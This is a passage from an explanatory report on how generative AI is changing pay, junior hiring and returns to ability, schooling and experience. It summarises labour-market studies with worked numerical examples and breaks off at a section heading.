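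Freelance work offers some early evidence that the mix of tasks within jobs is changing. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, compared AI-related job postings with others. The AI-related postings included slightly more tasks each and more often combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together before generative AI. Their fixed-price budgets were about 52 per cent higher than for other work in the same category and month. This suggests that clients pay more for people who can combine several abilities, but clients with AI projects may simply have larger projects or more money. OpenAI and Upwork also benefit from the impression that AI creates well-paid work.

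### Pay when managers cannot see effort

In all of these models, workers do what their job requires. Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics*, study teams in which the manager can see whether a project succeeds but not who worked hard on it. The workers are equally capable and act one after another, and each can see whether the previous one made an effort.

The manager pays each worker a bonus if the project succeeds. The cheapest scheme, which the economist Eyal Winter worked out in 2010, encourages people to slack off if the person before them did. One person's slacking then spreads to everyone after them, which makes it much less tempting. To keep a worker honest, the bonus has to be at least:

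bonus = cost of effort ÷ (chance of success if everyone works − chance if this worker and everyone after them slacks off)

The table applies this formula to two teams of three in which effort costs each worker $100. Both teams have a 90 per cent chance of success if everyone works and a 10 per cent chance if nobody does. They differ in how much the tasks depend on one another.

| | Strongly complementary tasks | Weakly complementary tasks |
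|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if one person works | 15% | 35% |
| Chance of success if two people work | 40% | 62% |
| First worker's bonus | $125 | $125 |
| Second worker's bonus | $133 | $182 |
| Third worker's bonus | $200 | $357 |

Stronger complementarity lowers the bonuses needed to keep workers from slacking off. Nobody works after the third worker and could follow their example, so only the direct damage from their own slacking can discourage them. That damage is 50 percentage points in the first team and 28 in the second, so the third worker needs a larger bonus in the second team.

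This is compatible with Kremer's model, in which complementarity raises the pay of able workers, because the two models explain different parts of pay. Kremer's workers differ in skill, and firms compete for the best ones because their skill is worth more alongside good colleagues. In Cheng and colleagues' model, all workers are equally able and are paid what it takes to stop them from slacking off. Both effects could occur in a real firm, since tight links between tasks make skilled workers more valuable and also make slacking easier to deter.

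AI changes the bonuses because it always makes an effort, whatever happened before it. In the model, workers cannot tell whether a colleague's work came from a person or from AI. Suppose the manager of the first team gives the last task to AI on one project in five. If the second worker slacks off, the AI may still do its part, so the team's chance of success falls by less than it would without AI. The second worker's bonus therefore has to rise from $133 to $143 and the first worker's from $125 to $127, while the third worker's stays at $200, which narrows the gap between the highest and lowest bonus.

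Cheng and colleagues find that a manager does best by using AI on some projects, chosen at random. In a team of three, the last worker is the most likely to be replaced. The middle worker never is, because the last worker can infer from the middle worker's behaviour what the first one did. A manager who replaced only the most expensive worker, on every project, could have to pay the others more than expected.

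In this model, pay gaps come from people's positions in the sequence. If a firm's pay gaps narrowed after it adopted AI, the reason could be that colleagues had become harder to monitor, rather than that ability had become worth less.

### Are firms replacing their juniors?

The hierarchy model predicts that AI that can work alone but has only basic knowledge will take over the work that junior staff do for the best experts. American payroll records show a pattern like this. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at clients of the payroll company ADP, up to June 2026. Since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and risen by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment of this age group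 in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest.

More experienced workers show no comparable gap. The shortfall for young workers has grown since July 2025, when it was 15 per cent, mainly because firms are hiring fewer young people rather than because more of them are leaving. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. In occupations where they mostly use it to help them work, employment has been flat or has grown, especially for experienced workers.

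Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused these changes. Exposed and less exposed occupations had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks after adjusting for how much education each occupation requires. The gap is also larger in the ADP data, which have a relatively high share of large firms and exposed jobs, than in national surveys. But it kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when technology firms are left out.

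The data also compare workers by age rather than ability, so they suggest that firms want fewer beginners, but not that firms value their best experienced people more. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the whole sample, so firms do not seem to be expanding quickly around their senior staff.

#### Firms that adopt AI

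A better test is to compare firms that have adopted AI with firms that have not. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, made this comparison using the online résumés of about 65 million people at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 3.7 per cent of firms had done so, but they were large and had about 16 per cent of the jobs.

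Junior employment at adopters followed the same trend as at other firms until the end of 2022, then fell about 9 per cent behind within six quarters. Senior employment had grown faster at adopters than at other firms since 2015 and continued to do so. As in the payroll data, the junior gap came mainly from slower hiring. Fewer juniors left adopting firms than before, and slightly more were promoted.

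Job advertisements help explain the decline. After 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in advertisements for junior posts at firms that had adopted AI, but not in those for senior posts. Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign that juniors at these firms were taking over senior tasks, even though AI had helped novices catch up with experts in some experiments.

They also found that the relative declines were largest for graduates of middle-ranking universities and smaller for graduates of the most and least prestigious ones. If prestige is a rough guide to ability, the strongest beginners were partly protected, but so were the weakest, perhaps because they cost less to employ. This doesn't fit the simple view that AI raises the returns to ability among the young.

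Junior employment began to fall in early 2023, which is puzzling because AI could do little work unsupervised at the time. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped filling posts they expected to automate soon. They cannot test this explanation, and they note that hiring might recover if firms expected too much of AI.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, reach a different conclusion using Danish data. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official employment records. They studied eleven exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and journalists. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut jobs, hired fewer young people or lost more of them than other workplaces, even when they also provided training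 and their own chatbot.

The two studies probably measure different kinds of adoption. A firm that hires a specialist to build AI into its work may be planning to automate tasks, while a workplace that encourages chatbots gives its staff an adviser. Garicano's distinction between AI that replaces workers and AI that advises them would predict this difference. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) also mentions evidence that firms adopting the coding assistant Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers. But the Danish data end in December 2024, before AI agents were widely used, so they cannot rule out later effects.

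Results from other Nordic countries are mixed. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) uses records of all private-sector jobs in Norway up to February 2026. It finds some decline in employment among young people in a few exposed occupations, such as software development. Young workers in the most exposed fifth of all occupations show no comparable decline, although that estimate is imprecise. The paper also describes a Swedish study in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quarter of occupations had fallen by 5.5 per cent by early 2025. The Swedish researchers attributed part of that fall to higher interest rates.

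#### Comparison with earlier downturns

Young workers often suffer most when employers cut back, whatever the reason. Meng and Chen tested whether the recent decline is unusual by applying the same classification of exposed industries to the periods around the 2001 and 2008–2009 recessions, before generative AI. They used administrative records from 21 US states to compare workers aged 22–24 with those aged 35–44.

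The measure is the fall in young workers' employment in exposed industries relative to other industries, minus the same figure for older workers. By this measure, the recent fall is about 16 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent around 2001 and 18 per cent around 2008–2009. An age gap of this size can therefore arise without AI.

In both earlier periods, employment in exposed industries fell for older workers as well as young ones. In the recent episode, it fell by about 13 per cent for young workers and rose by about 2 per cent for older ones, though the rise is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This is what we would expect if AI replaced beginners' work and helped experienced workers, but it could also mean that firms kept experienced staff and stopped recruiting. A second source, the national household survey, shows a smaller relative fall of about 12 per cent, which nearly disappears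 under another method of calculation.

Together, these studies give good evidence that American employers are hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, but weaker evidence that AI is the main reason. The strongest evidence that AI plays a role is that the decline is concentrated in firms that build AI into their work and in occupations where AI does tasks rather than helping workers do them.

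### What juniors learn from the work

Cutting junior work can also cost a firm some of the expertise it relies on. Doing one task often makes a worker better at another, which is the idea behind *Workflows and Automation*. Its author, Philip Trammell, gives an example in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026). A programmer spends half the day writing code and half debugging it, and AI takes over the writing. People debug code more slowly if they did not write it. In an eight-hour day:

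- If the programmer debugs AI's code just as fast as their own, the work takes four hours instead of eight.
- If they are 80 per cent as productive, it takes five hours.
- If they are half as productive, it takes eight hours, and AI has saved no time.

Trammell thinks this also explains why firms do not employ separate "coders" and "debuggers".

The same link between tasks holds over a whole career. A junior lawyer who has read thousands of contracts learns to recognise a bad clause, and later uses that knowledge to advise clients. If AI reads the contracts, the firm loses nothing this year but may have nobody to take over from the partners later.

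The loss would take a long time to appear. For example, if an occupation has 100 seniors and a tenth of them retire each year, it can keep that number constant by hiring 20 juniors a year, half of whom become seniors after five years. If it cuts hiring to 16 juniors a year, the number of seniors stays at 100 for five years, then falls to about 92 by the tenth year and to 80 in the long run.

As seniors became scarcer, their pay would probably rise. Removing junior work could therefore raise the returns to existing expertise even if AI did not make seniors any better at their jobs. Current experts would gain, while equally talented beginners would have fewer chances to become experts. These effects would be small if AI could do senior work before seniors became scarce.

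Individual firms have little reason to prevent the shortage, because a junior they pay to train can take the skill to a competitor. Juniors could in principle accept lower pay in return for training, but one person's pay cut is too small to change a firm's decision to automate.

Firms do capture some of the benefit. *Worker Skills and Organizational Spillovers* describes a randomised training programme at a Colombian government agency. The programme improved the trained workers' output and raised their managers' productivity by nearly as much, partly because trained workers sent their managers fewer emails. Skilled juniors therefore make seniors more productive as well as eventually replacing them. But an AI assistant that answered juniors' questions might save managers the same time without training anyone.

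*Automation Learning and Career Dynamics* models how an economy can end up with too little learning. Workers learn by doing tasks and may later become managers, who maintain the range of new tasks that people can learn from. Some economies can settle into either of two states, one with more learning than the other. Cheaper automation makes people better off and increases learning further in the first state, but in the second it pushes the economy into a "human-capital trap", in which people learn too little to create the new work that would teach them more. In the model, the best policy taxes the profits from automation and subsidises the spending that keeps new tasks coming, at the same rate.

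## From higher output to higher pay

If experienced staff became scarce, their pay could rise even if their output stayed the same. Workers can also produce more and earn the same. In a 2025 paper, Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish workers had widely adopted chatbots and that their tasks had changed, but they could rule out an average effect on earnings of more than 1 per cent.

What a firm will pay a worker is limited by its best alternative, which may be another person as well as a machine. Suppose a firm's best analyst brings in $300,000 a year, while the best available replacement would bring in $250,000 and accept a salary of $100,000. The firm would keep $150,000 with the replacement, so it would pay the best analyst up to $150,000. AI then raises the best analyst's output to $400,000:

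- If AI raises the replacement's output to $350,000, the most the firm would pay the best analyst stays at $150,000.
- If AI raises it to $390,000, the limit falls to $110,000.
- If AI raises it only to $300,000, the limit rises to $200,000.

The best analyst's output rises by a third in every case, so the limit on pay depends on what AI does for the replacement.

The owner of the AI can also take part of the gain. In the third case, suppose a single company sells the tool and charges $90,000 a year per user. The firm would buy it for the best analyst, whose output it raises by $100,000, but not for the replacement, whose output it raises by only $50,000. The limit on the analyst's pay would then be $160,000 instead of $200,000.

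### When one person can serve the whole market

In Sherwin Rosen's superstar theory, pay can also rise far more than ability when lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent and one seller can reach a large market. Clement's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* (2002) gives the example of the phonograph, which carried the tenor Enrico Caruso's voice around the world.

Suppose a city has 10,000 music fans who each buy one ticket a night, and each fan will pay $1 more for every extra point of quality. The best singer has a quality of 10, the second-best has 9, and many ordinary singers have 8. Any of them could earn $500 a night in other work.

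| Fans one singer can reach | Singers the city needs | Best singer earns | Second-best singer earns | Ordinary singer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | $700 | $600 | $500 |
| 1,000 | 10 | $2,500 | $1,500 | $500 |
| 10,000 | 1 | $10,500 | $500, in other work | $500, in other work |

When singers perform in rooms of 100 people, ordinary singers must charge $5 a ticket to earn $500, so the best singer can charge $7. Once a broadcast reaches all 10,000 fans, the second-best singer would perform for as little as 5 cents a ticket, but the best singer can charge $1.05 and still attract every fan. The best singer remains 11 per cent better than the second-best, but now earns 21 times as much instead of 17 per cent more.

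Both of Rosen's conditions matter. If fans enjoyed a slightly longer show by the second-best singer as much as the best singer's show, the second-best singer could match the best by performing 11 per cent longer. The extra time would be worth $556, so the best singer could earn no more than about $556. A second singer with a quality of 10 would also bring the price back down to about 5 cents.

Superstar pay does not require a monopoly. Clement describes a model by Michele Boldrin and David Levine in which cheaper copying at first raises all performers' pay, because lower prices bring in more buyers. As copying improves further, the least able performers are crowded out, until the best one serves the whole market. Data on American occupations fit the idea that the number of people a worker can reach affects pay. Actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while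 the same ratio for truck drivers is only 1.4.

AI can strengthen one of Rosen's conditions by helping experts apply their judgement to many more cases, and weaken the other by improving the work of everyone below the best. In the broadcast example, if AI raised the second-best singer's quality from 9 to 9.9, the best singer could charge only 15 cents a ticket and would earn $1,500 instead of $10,500.

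According to Autor's lecture slides *Superstars & Mediocrities* (2026), pay need not be proportional to skill when output also depends on the job, equipment or customers a worker is matched with.

### The pay of AI researchers

Few jobs have larger pay gaps than AI research. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies AI trends, roughly estimates that postdoctoral researchers earn $50,000 a year and the most sought-after researchers at leading AI companies earn more than $30 million. Most of their colleagues at those companies earn around $1 million. The estimates for the highest paid rely on news reports.

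Epoch AI thinks AI research meets both of Rosen's conditions. One researcher's improvement to a model can reach all the model's users, and ChatGPT alone had almost a billion users when the essay came out in May. Hiring more researchers is a poor substitute for hiring better ones, because computing power limits how many ideas a company can test. In Epoch AI's example, a company can run ten large experiments at a time. A top researcher gets useful insights from three of them, and a very good researcher gets them from two. Hiring more very good researchers adds little, because they find the same two insights.

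Competition between companies decides how much of this value the researcher receives. Suppose a researcher would be worth $100 million to one company, $80 million to a second and $1 million to any other employer. If the second company weren't hiring, the first could get the researcher for slightly more than $1 million. If the second is hiring, the first has to offer more than $80 million. Pay therefore falls between the best rival offer and the researcher's value to the first company, which depends on the scale of its business.

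Many people also see AI development as a race with an enormous prize, which raises both limits. A researcher who improves a company's chance of winning a $1 trillion prize by a hundredth of a percentage point would be worth $100 million to it. Epoch AI links this reasoning to the $100 million pay packages that Meta allegedly offered OpenAI's researchers. It also notes that such pay could exceed the researcher's value to society, since one company's better chance of winning comes partly from reducing its rivals' chances.

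None of this depends on AI tools making researchers more productive. The market for the AI these companies sell is so large that a slightly better researcher would be very valuable even without such tools. Epoch AI does expect AI agents to raise the output and pay of people with deep research intuition and management experience, but it offers no pay data to support this forecast.

The pay gap is also a poor measure of the gap in ability. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run, so a company that hires them also buys that knowledge, and many of them manage teams. Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure the quality of researchers, so it cannot separate the effects of ability, knowledge and management on pay. It adds that another top researcher may be worth much less to a company that already has several. The best researcher may therefore be only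 slightly better than a colleague who earns a tenth as much.

### Credit and bargaining power

Many capable people work in firms where nobody can observe exactly what they contributed. In "Star Advantage", a 2026 article in *Human Resource Management*, Matthew Call, Kaifeng Jiang and Connor Idso distinguish creating value with AI from capturing it. According to a summary by Antoine Buteau, they expect the strongest employees to do better at both in work that depends on judgement.

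The article argues that stars create more value with AI because they know what to ask it and when to ignore its answers. They also have more freedom to experiment and more important problems to work on. Success then brings them more trust, better projects and further success. The article calls this an "AI-specific Matthew Effect", after the sociologists' name for advantages that build on themselves.

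According to the argument about credit, the pay gap between stars and average employees could grow even if AI eliminated the gap in output. If both produce equally good reports with the same AI tool, a manager may attribute the star's report to good judgement and the other to the software. Pay and promotion follow performance reviews, so this difference in credit could raise the star's pay relative to the average employee's.

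An employee's bargaining power depends on whether they can take their AI-assisted way of working to another job. Suppose AI raises a star's output from $300,000 to $400,000. If the gain comes from the star's own prompts and automations, the star would produce $400,000 at a rival firm too, and the rival can bid up to that amount. If it comes from a company system that draws on the company's own data, the star would produce only $300,000 elsewhere, and the employer can keep most of the extra $100,000.

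"Star Advantage" is a theoretical article that draws on earlier research and does not test these claims. Evidence from other studies on the first claim is mixed. The strongest business owners in Kenya gained the most from AI, while the strongest support agents gained the least. Researchers could test the claim about bargaining power by comparing pay rises at firms where employees build their own AI tools with those at firms that provide a shared system.

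### Freelancers and their clients

Early evidence on freelancers goes against the logic of "Star Advantage", which implies that the best of them should have gained from AI, since freelancers usually own their tools and keep whatever AI saves them. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* describes a study by Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou in which freelancers in occupations more exposed to AI won 2 per cent fewer contracts and earned 5 per cent less after the AI releases of 2022. High earners had the steepest falls in both job prospects and pay, according to *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a summary by the study's publisher, INFORMS.

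Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, asked what clients were paying attention to when they hired. They followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork, who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. For every quarter, they built a model that predicted how many contracts each freelancer would win from four kinds of information:

- how freelancers described themselves
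- their education, employment and portfolio
- their ratings and feedback from earlier clients
- their hourly rate.

They then calculated how much each kind contributed to the prediction and compared the changes after ChatGPT's release across job categories.

In the most exposed categories, such as translation, the contribution of the first three kinds of information fell by 7.8 per cent relative to unexposed categories, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1 per cent. In the last four quarters, the fall was 10.1 per cent and the rise was 1.8 per cent. Siddiq and Zhang conclude that AI is commoditising freelance work.

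These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The four contributions have to add up to predicted demand. Actual demand fell by about 7 per cent in the most exposed categories relative to unexposed ones, so the contributions had to fall by about as much in total. A profile also shows what kind of work someone does, so if clients needed fewer translators, the word "translator" would predict fewer contracts even if clients cared as much as ever about how good the translator was.

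Siddiq and Zhang's second test avoids most of this problem because it compares stronger and weaker freelancers. They divided freelancers in half by how much their profiles had helped them win contracts before ChatGPT. After its release, the ratio of the top half's contracts to the bottom half's fell by about 6 per cent more in the most exposed categories than in unexposed ones. In the last four quarters, the difference was about 10 per cent. If strong freelancers had been winning twice as many contracts as weak ones, a 10 per cent fall would leave them with about 1.8 times as many.

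In the last four quarters, clients in exposed categories also shifted towards cheaper freelancers. Freelancers who charged more had been winning more contracts than those who charged less, and this lead shrank by about 8 per cent more in the most exposed categories. If clients had started to treat a high price as a sign of quality, the lead should have grown. Over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, the shift was too small to distinguish from chance.

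The study counts contracts but does not measure their value, so it cannot show how much income strong freelancers lost. It also uses profiles and hourly rates as of March 2026 and leaves out people who had closed their accounts by then. Firms that care most about quality may have left the platform or hired permanent staff, which would produce the same pattern even if no client's preferences had changed.

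One possible reason for the shift is that profiles have become less informative. Several studies have found that clients and employers learn less from cover letters now that AI can write them. But Siddiq and Zhang found that credentials and past ratings, which AI cannot easily fake, also predicted fewer contracts. New competition may matter as well. A study of 312,143 freelancers on a global platform, reported by Knowledge at Wharton, found that new freelancers joined in large numbers after ChatGPT's release. Total earnings and contracts held steady, while the skill gap narrowed.

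Freelance work may be unusually easy to commoditise, because clients buy a single piece of work with a clear result and may never hire the same person again. In terms of Rosen's model, AI lets a good translator serve more clients, but it also makes a cheaper translator, or the software alone, a closer substitute. Prices have not fallen for every kind of work, though. The study by OpenAI and Upwork found that clients with AI projects on the same platform offered higher budgets.

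### High pay that does not reflect ability

Automation can also reduce the pay of people who earn more than they could elsewhere. Economists call the extra amount a *rent*. It can come from a union contract, a licence that keeps competitors out, or an employer's decision to pay well so that staff work hard and stay.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024) argue in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that rents give firms a stronger reason to automate. Suppose a worker costs a firm $30 to do a task but could earn only $22 for the same effort in another job, so the rent is $8. A machine can do the task for $26. The firm saves $4 by automating, but the economy loses $4, because it spends $26 on the machine and gains only $22 worth of work elsewhere. Without the rent, the worker would cost $22 and the firm would not automate.

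Pay therefore becomes more equal among people with similar characteristics, as those in the best-paid jobs move to ordinary ones. In American data from 1980 to 2016, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that within groups of workers exposed to automation, wages fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles. The automated jobs had paid, on average, about 35 per cent more than those workers could earn elsewhere. The loss of this extra pay explains a fifth of the fall in exposed groups' relative wages.

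Even so, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation accounts for 52 per cent of the rise in inequality between groups since 1980, and that 10 of those 52 percentage points come from lost rents. They also estimate that replacing workers who earned rents offset 60 to 90 per cent of the productivity gains from automation.

This evidence is about high pay, not high ability. Acemoglu and Restrepo's definition of rents excludes the higher wages paid for specialised skills, so their results do not show that automation targets the most capable people. They do show why a study of pay could find that AI hurts high earners even if it raises the returns to skill. A lawyer's income, for example, may include both a reward for good judgement and a rent that licensing protects. The data also end before generative AI, and the machines and software of that period mostly replaced workers without a college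 degree.

### Returns to schooling and experience

Most wage surveys record age and education but not ability, so economists often study the *return* to a year of schooling or experience, meaning how much more a person with one extra year earns. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) compares these returns in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI and the quarter least exposed, using a large American household survey from 2018 to June 2026. Lawyers, financial managers and software developers are in the most exposed quarter, and truck drivers and waiters are in the least exposed.

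Their theory is that schooling mainly provides knowledge that people can write down, while experience mainly provides judgement that comes from practice. AI makes the first kind easy to get. Suppose an extra year of school raises a worker's written-down knowledge by 10 per cent, and pay rises by three-quarters of that, or 7.5 per cent. If AI adds a quarter as much written-down knowledge as the worker had before that year, the year raises the total by only 8 per cent and pay by 6 per cent. Judgement becomes more valuable if the two kinds of knowledge are complements. But some experience consists of routines for the old way of working, and these lose value.

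Before November 2022, the return to a year of schooling in exposed jobs was 7.5 log points (for small changes, log points are close to percentages). It then fell by 0.55 log points relative to the least exposed jobs. The pay advantage of a worker with four more years of schooling than a colleague fell from about 35 to 32 per cent. In the theory's simplest version, a fall of this size would require AI to supply only about 8 per cent as much written-down knowledge as workers have.

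The return to a year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for people three years into their careers, did not change measurably at 15 years, and fell by 0.12 at 25 years. The steeper rise in pay early on puts beginners further behind colleagues in mid-career. Added up, the estimates imply that someone with 18 years of experience gained about 2 per cent relative to someone with three years, and someone with 30 years lost about 1 per cent relative to someone with 18.

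The result for schooling depends on how the study treats high earners. The survey data omit exact pay above about $150,000 a year, and since April 2023 they have given an average instead. This affects 11.5 per cent of the records in exposed jobs but only 0.7 per cent in the least exposed. Levy Yeyati and colleagues therefore estimate the hidden wages, assuming that pay follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The table compares their main estimates with alternatives, in log points.

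| Method | Return to a year of schooling | Return to experience at 3 years | Return to experience at 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −0.55 | +0.26 | −0.12 |
| Same pay cap in every year | −0.53 | +0.25 | −0.12 |
| Separate starting returns for each occupation | −0.58 | +0.26 | −0.11 |
| Survey's average figures taken at face value | −0.09 | still rises | still falls |
| A different measure of AI exposure | −0.42 | much weaker rise | still falls |

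The survey's averages are probably misleading, because the survey gives every high earner in a month the same pay, whatever their education. The weakness in the last row is more serious. The early-career result, which comes closest to showing a rising return to judgement, depends on which jobs count as exposed. The late-career fall is also uncertain, because the gap may have started to move before ChatGPT's release.

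The return to schooling fell most, by 0.91 log points, in the first year after the release, when AI was still weak. This timing is as puzzling as that of the drop in junior hiring. Firms have also been hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, and the resulting change in who works in those jobs could affect the results. A working paper by Absawy (2026) uses the same survey and finds that the education premium rose, but Levy Yeyati and colleagues suspect that its treatment of high earners may explain the difference.

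*AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (Davis, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, February 2026) compares occupations instead. Since autumn 2022, average weekly wages had risen by 16.7 per cent in computer systems design, compared with 7.5 per cent nationally, while employment in the sector had fallen by 5 per cent. Across 205 occupations, however, exposure to AI was unrelated to wage growth.

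A relationship appeared once Davis took account of the *experience premium*, the percentage by which experienced workers in an occupation earn more than beginners. The median was 40 per cent. It was below 10 per cent for fast-food cooks and above 100 per cent for lawyers. Davis then estimated how much annual wage growth changed when an occupation's exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher:

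- With no experience premium, wage growth was 0.28 percentage points lower.
- With the median premium, it was 0.05 points lower, which is too small to distinguish from zero.
- With a premium at the 90th percentile, it was about 0.2 points higher.

Davis's estimates show that pay has grown faster in occupations exposed to AI where experience was already valuable. Davis concludes that returns to experience are rising in exposed occupations and that AI replaces beginners while helping experienced workers. Both conclusions are plausible but go beyond the estimates, which do not show that the experience premium itself has grown.

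Hiring fewer beginners could also produce this pattern without anyone getting a rise. Suppose beginners in an occupation earn $35 an hour and experienced workers earn $70. If the share of beginners falls from 20 to 15 per cent, the average wage rises 2.8 per cent, from $63 to $64.75. In an occupation with no experience premium, the same change in hiring would not change the average wage.

Schooling and experience are also imperfect measures of capability. Levy Yeyati and colleagues count an engineering degree and a literature degree as the same number of years of schooling. They calculate experience from age and years of schooling, so ten years out of work count as ten years of experience. Employers may also pay graduates more because a degree signals ability. If AI gives employers other ways to judge applicants, the return to schooling could fall even if the return to ability rose. Two programmers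 of the same age with the same degree look identical in these data, even if one is far better than the other, so neither study can show whether AI has widened the pay gap between them.

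## Occupations and the whole economy

A worker who becomes more productive can still lose the job, because colleagues have become more productive too and customers may not want everything the workers can now make. The number of workers an occupation keeps depends on *demand elasticity*, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent.

Imas gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day, until a new tool lets each of them make ten. If customers still want only ten calculators, the firm needs one worker and dismisses nine. If customers buy many more at a lower price, the firm may hire. The table gives figures for this example, assuming that wages are the only cost and that competition passes the whole saving on to customers, so the price falls by 90 per cent.

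| Demand elasticity | Calculators sold a day | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 3 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 316 | 32 |

Employment rises only if the elasticity of demand is above one, and the threshold is higher when wages are only part of the cost. If materials make up half the price, a tenfold rise in output per worker lowers the price by only 45 per cent. At an elasticity of 1.5, the firm then sells about 25 calculators and needs two or three workers. The firm would need an elasticity of almost 4 to keep all ten workers.

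A single firm usually faces more elastic demand than its whole occupation, because it can take customers from its rivals. The first firm to adopt AI may therefore hire while the occupation shrinks. In a shrinking occupation, firms will probably keep their best people, so part of the return to ability is job security, which average pay does not measure.

### What exposure scores add up

Exposure measures do not account for demand. The best-known, from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), counts a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes. By this measure, about 80 per cent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent had at least half. The definition covers tasks where AI helps a person as well as those it takes over, and the paper does not predict when firms will adopt the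 technology.

People often read the scores as forecasts anyway. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a ranking of occupations in which a language model scored how digital each job was. It spread quickly as a list of jobs about to disappear, and he had to explain that he never meant it as a forecast.

Even a careful score can mislead, because it adds up tasks as if automating one had no effect on the others. Suppose AI can take over five of a job's ten tasks, giving a score of 50 per cent. If the tasks are separate, the same output needs half as many people. If they are complements, the occupation could grow, because the focus effect makes each worker's output more valuable. Under the O-ring formula, that output becomes 5.7 times as valuable if the machines do their tasks as well as the worker did and quality on the remaining tasks rises with the square root of the time spent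 on them.

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, measured how exposed workers' tasks were to AI and machine learning between 2010 and 2023, and compared firms and occupations over time. Higher average exposure reduced a firm's demand for an occupation, but for the same average, demand held up better when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks.

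For example, suppose an hour of a worker's time is worth $40 in each of ten tasks:

- If AI makes human work worth 30 per cent less in every task, the worker's time is worth $28 an hour wherever they spend it.
- If AI makes human work worthless in three tasks and leaves the other seven alone, the worker can move to those seven and still be worth close to $40 an hour. The figure is a little lower if the extra time on them adds less than the first hours did.

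Average exposure is 30 per cent in both cases. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast telephone operators, whose whole job disappeared when switching became automatic, with academic economists, who can spend more time on research when a tool files their expense reports.

Hampole and colleagues found that AI had only modest effects on overall employment, because firms that adopted it became more productive and needed more labour elsewhere. They used firms' past patterns of hiring from particular universities to separate the effect of AI from other differences between firms. But most of the period they studied came before generative AI, and a tool that can help with nearly every task in an office job would leave workers in that job with less other work to move to.

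### Winners and losers in one occupation

Workers in Hampole and colleagues' model start out identical, so the model cannot show which of them gain. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, give each worker a different set of skills. Workers choose the occupation that pays them best, and each occupation requires a bundle of tasks, including some they are not good at. When AI takes over one task, workers spend the freed time on the remaining tasks, and their pay depends more on the skills those tasks need.

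In the table's simplified version, an office job is 60 per cent processing information and 40 per cent dealing with customers, and pay is processing skill to the power of 0.6, multiplied by customer skill to the power of 0.4. AI then takes over the processing, so pay depends only on customer skill. Each worker could earn 1.10 in another occupation.

| Worker | Processing skill | Customer skill | Pay in this job before | Pay in this job after | What happens |
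|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.28 | 1.00 | Leaves for 1.10, a loss of 14% |
| B | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.18 | 1.50 | Stays, a gain of 28% |
| C | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.83 | 1.80 | Joins from a job paying 1.10, a gain of 64% |

Average pay in the occupation rises by 35 per cent, from 1.23 to 1.65, although one of the two people who worked there at the start earns less than before. A and B were similarly capable, each with one strength and one ordinary skill. They fared differently because AI took over the strength of only one of them.

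Freund and Mann estimated workers' skills from a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979. For example, if someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, their engineering salary shows how well they code, and their salary as an economist then shows how well they write. Freund and Mann also grouped about 19,000 detailed tasks into 38 kinds and estimated how much time workers in each occupation spend on each kind. One kind of task took up more than half the time in only 2 per cent of occupations.

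They then simulated automating the tasks most exposed to language models, and the results followed the pattern in the table. People who had chosen office and administrative jobs because they were good at processing information left and earned less, while colleagues who were better at coordination or dealing with customers stayed and earned more. The largest gains went to people who had avoided these jobs because they were poor at the part AI now does.

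People differ more in their skill at tasks exposed to language models than at tasks that industrial robots took over. An occupation's average pay may therefore be a worse guide to what happens to its workers than it was in earlier waves of automation. These results come from simulations that hold the price of each occupation's output fixed. If AI made office services much cheaper, B and C would gain less.

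### When AI makes a task easier

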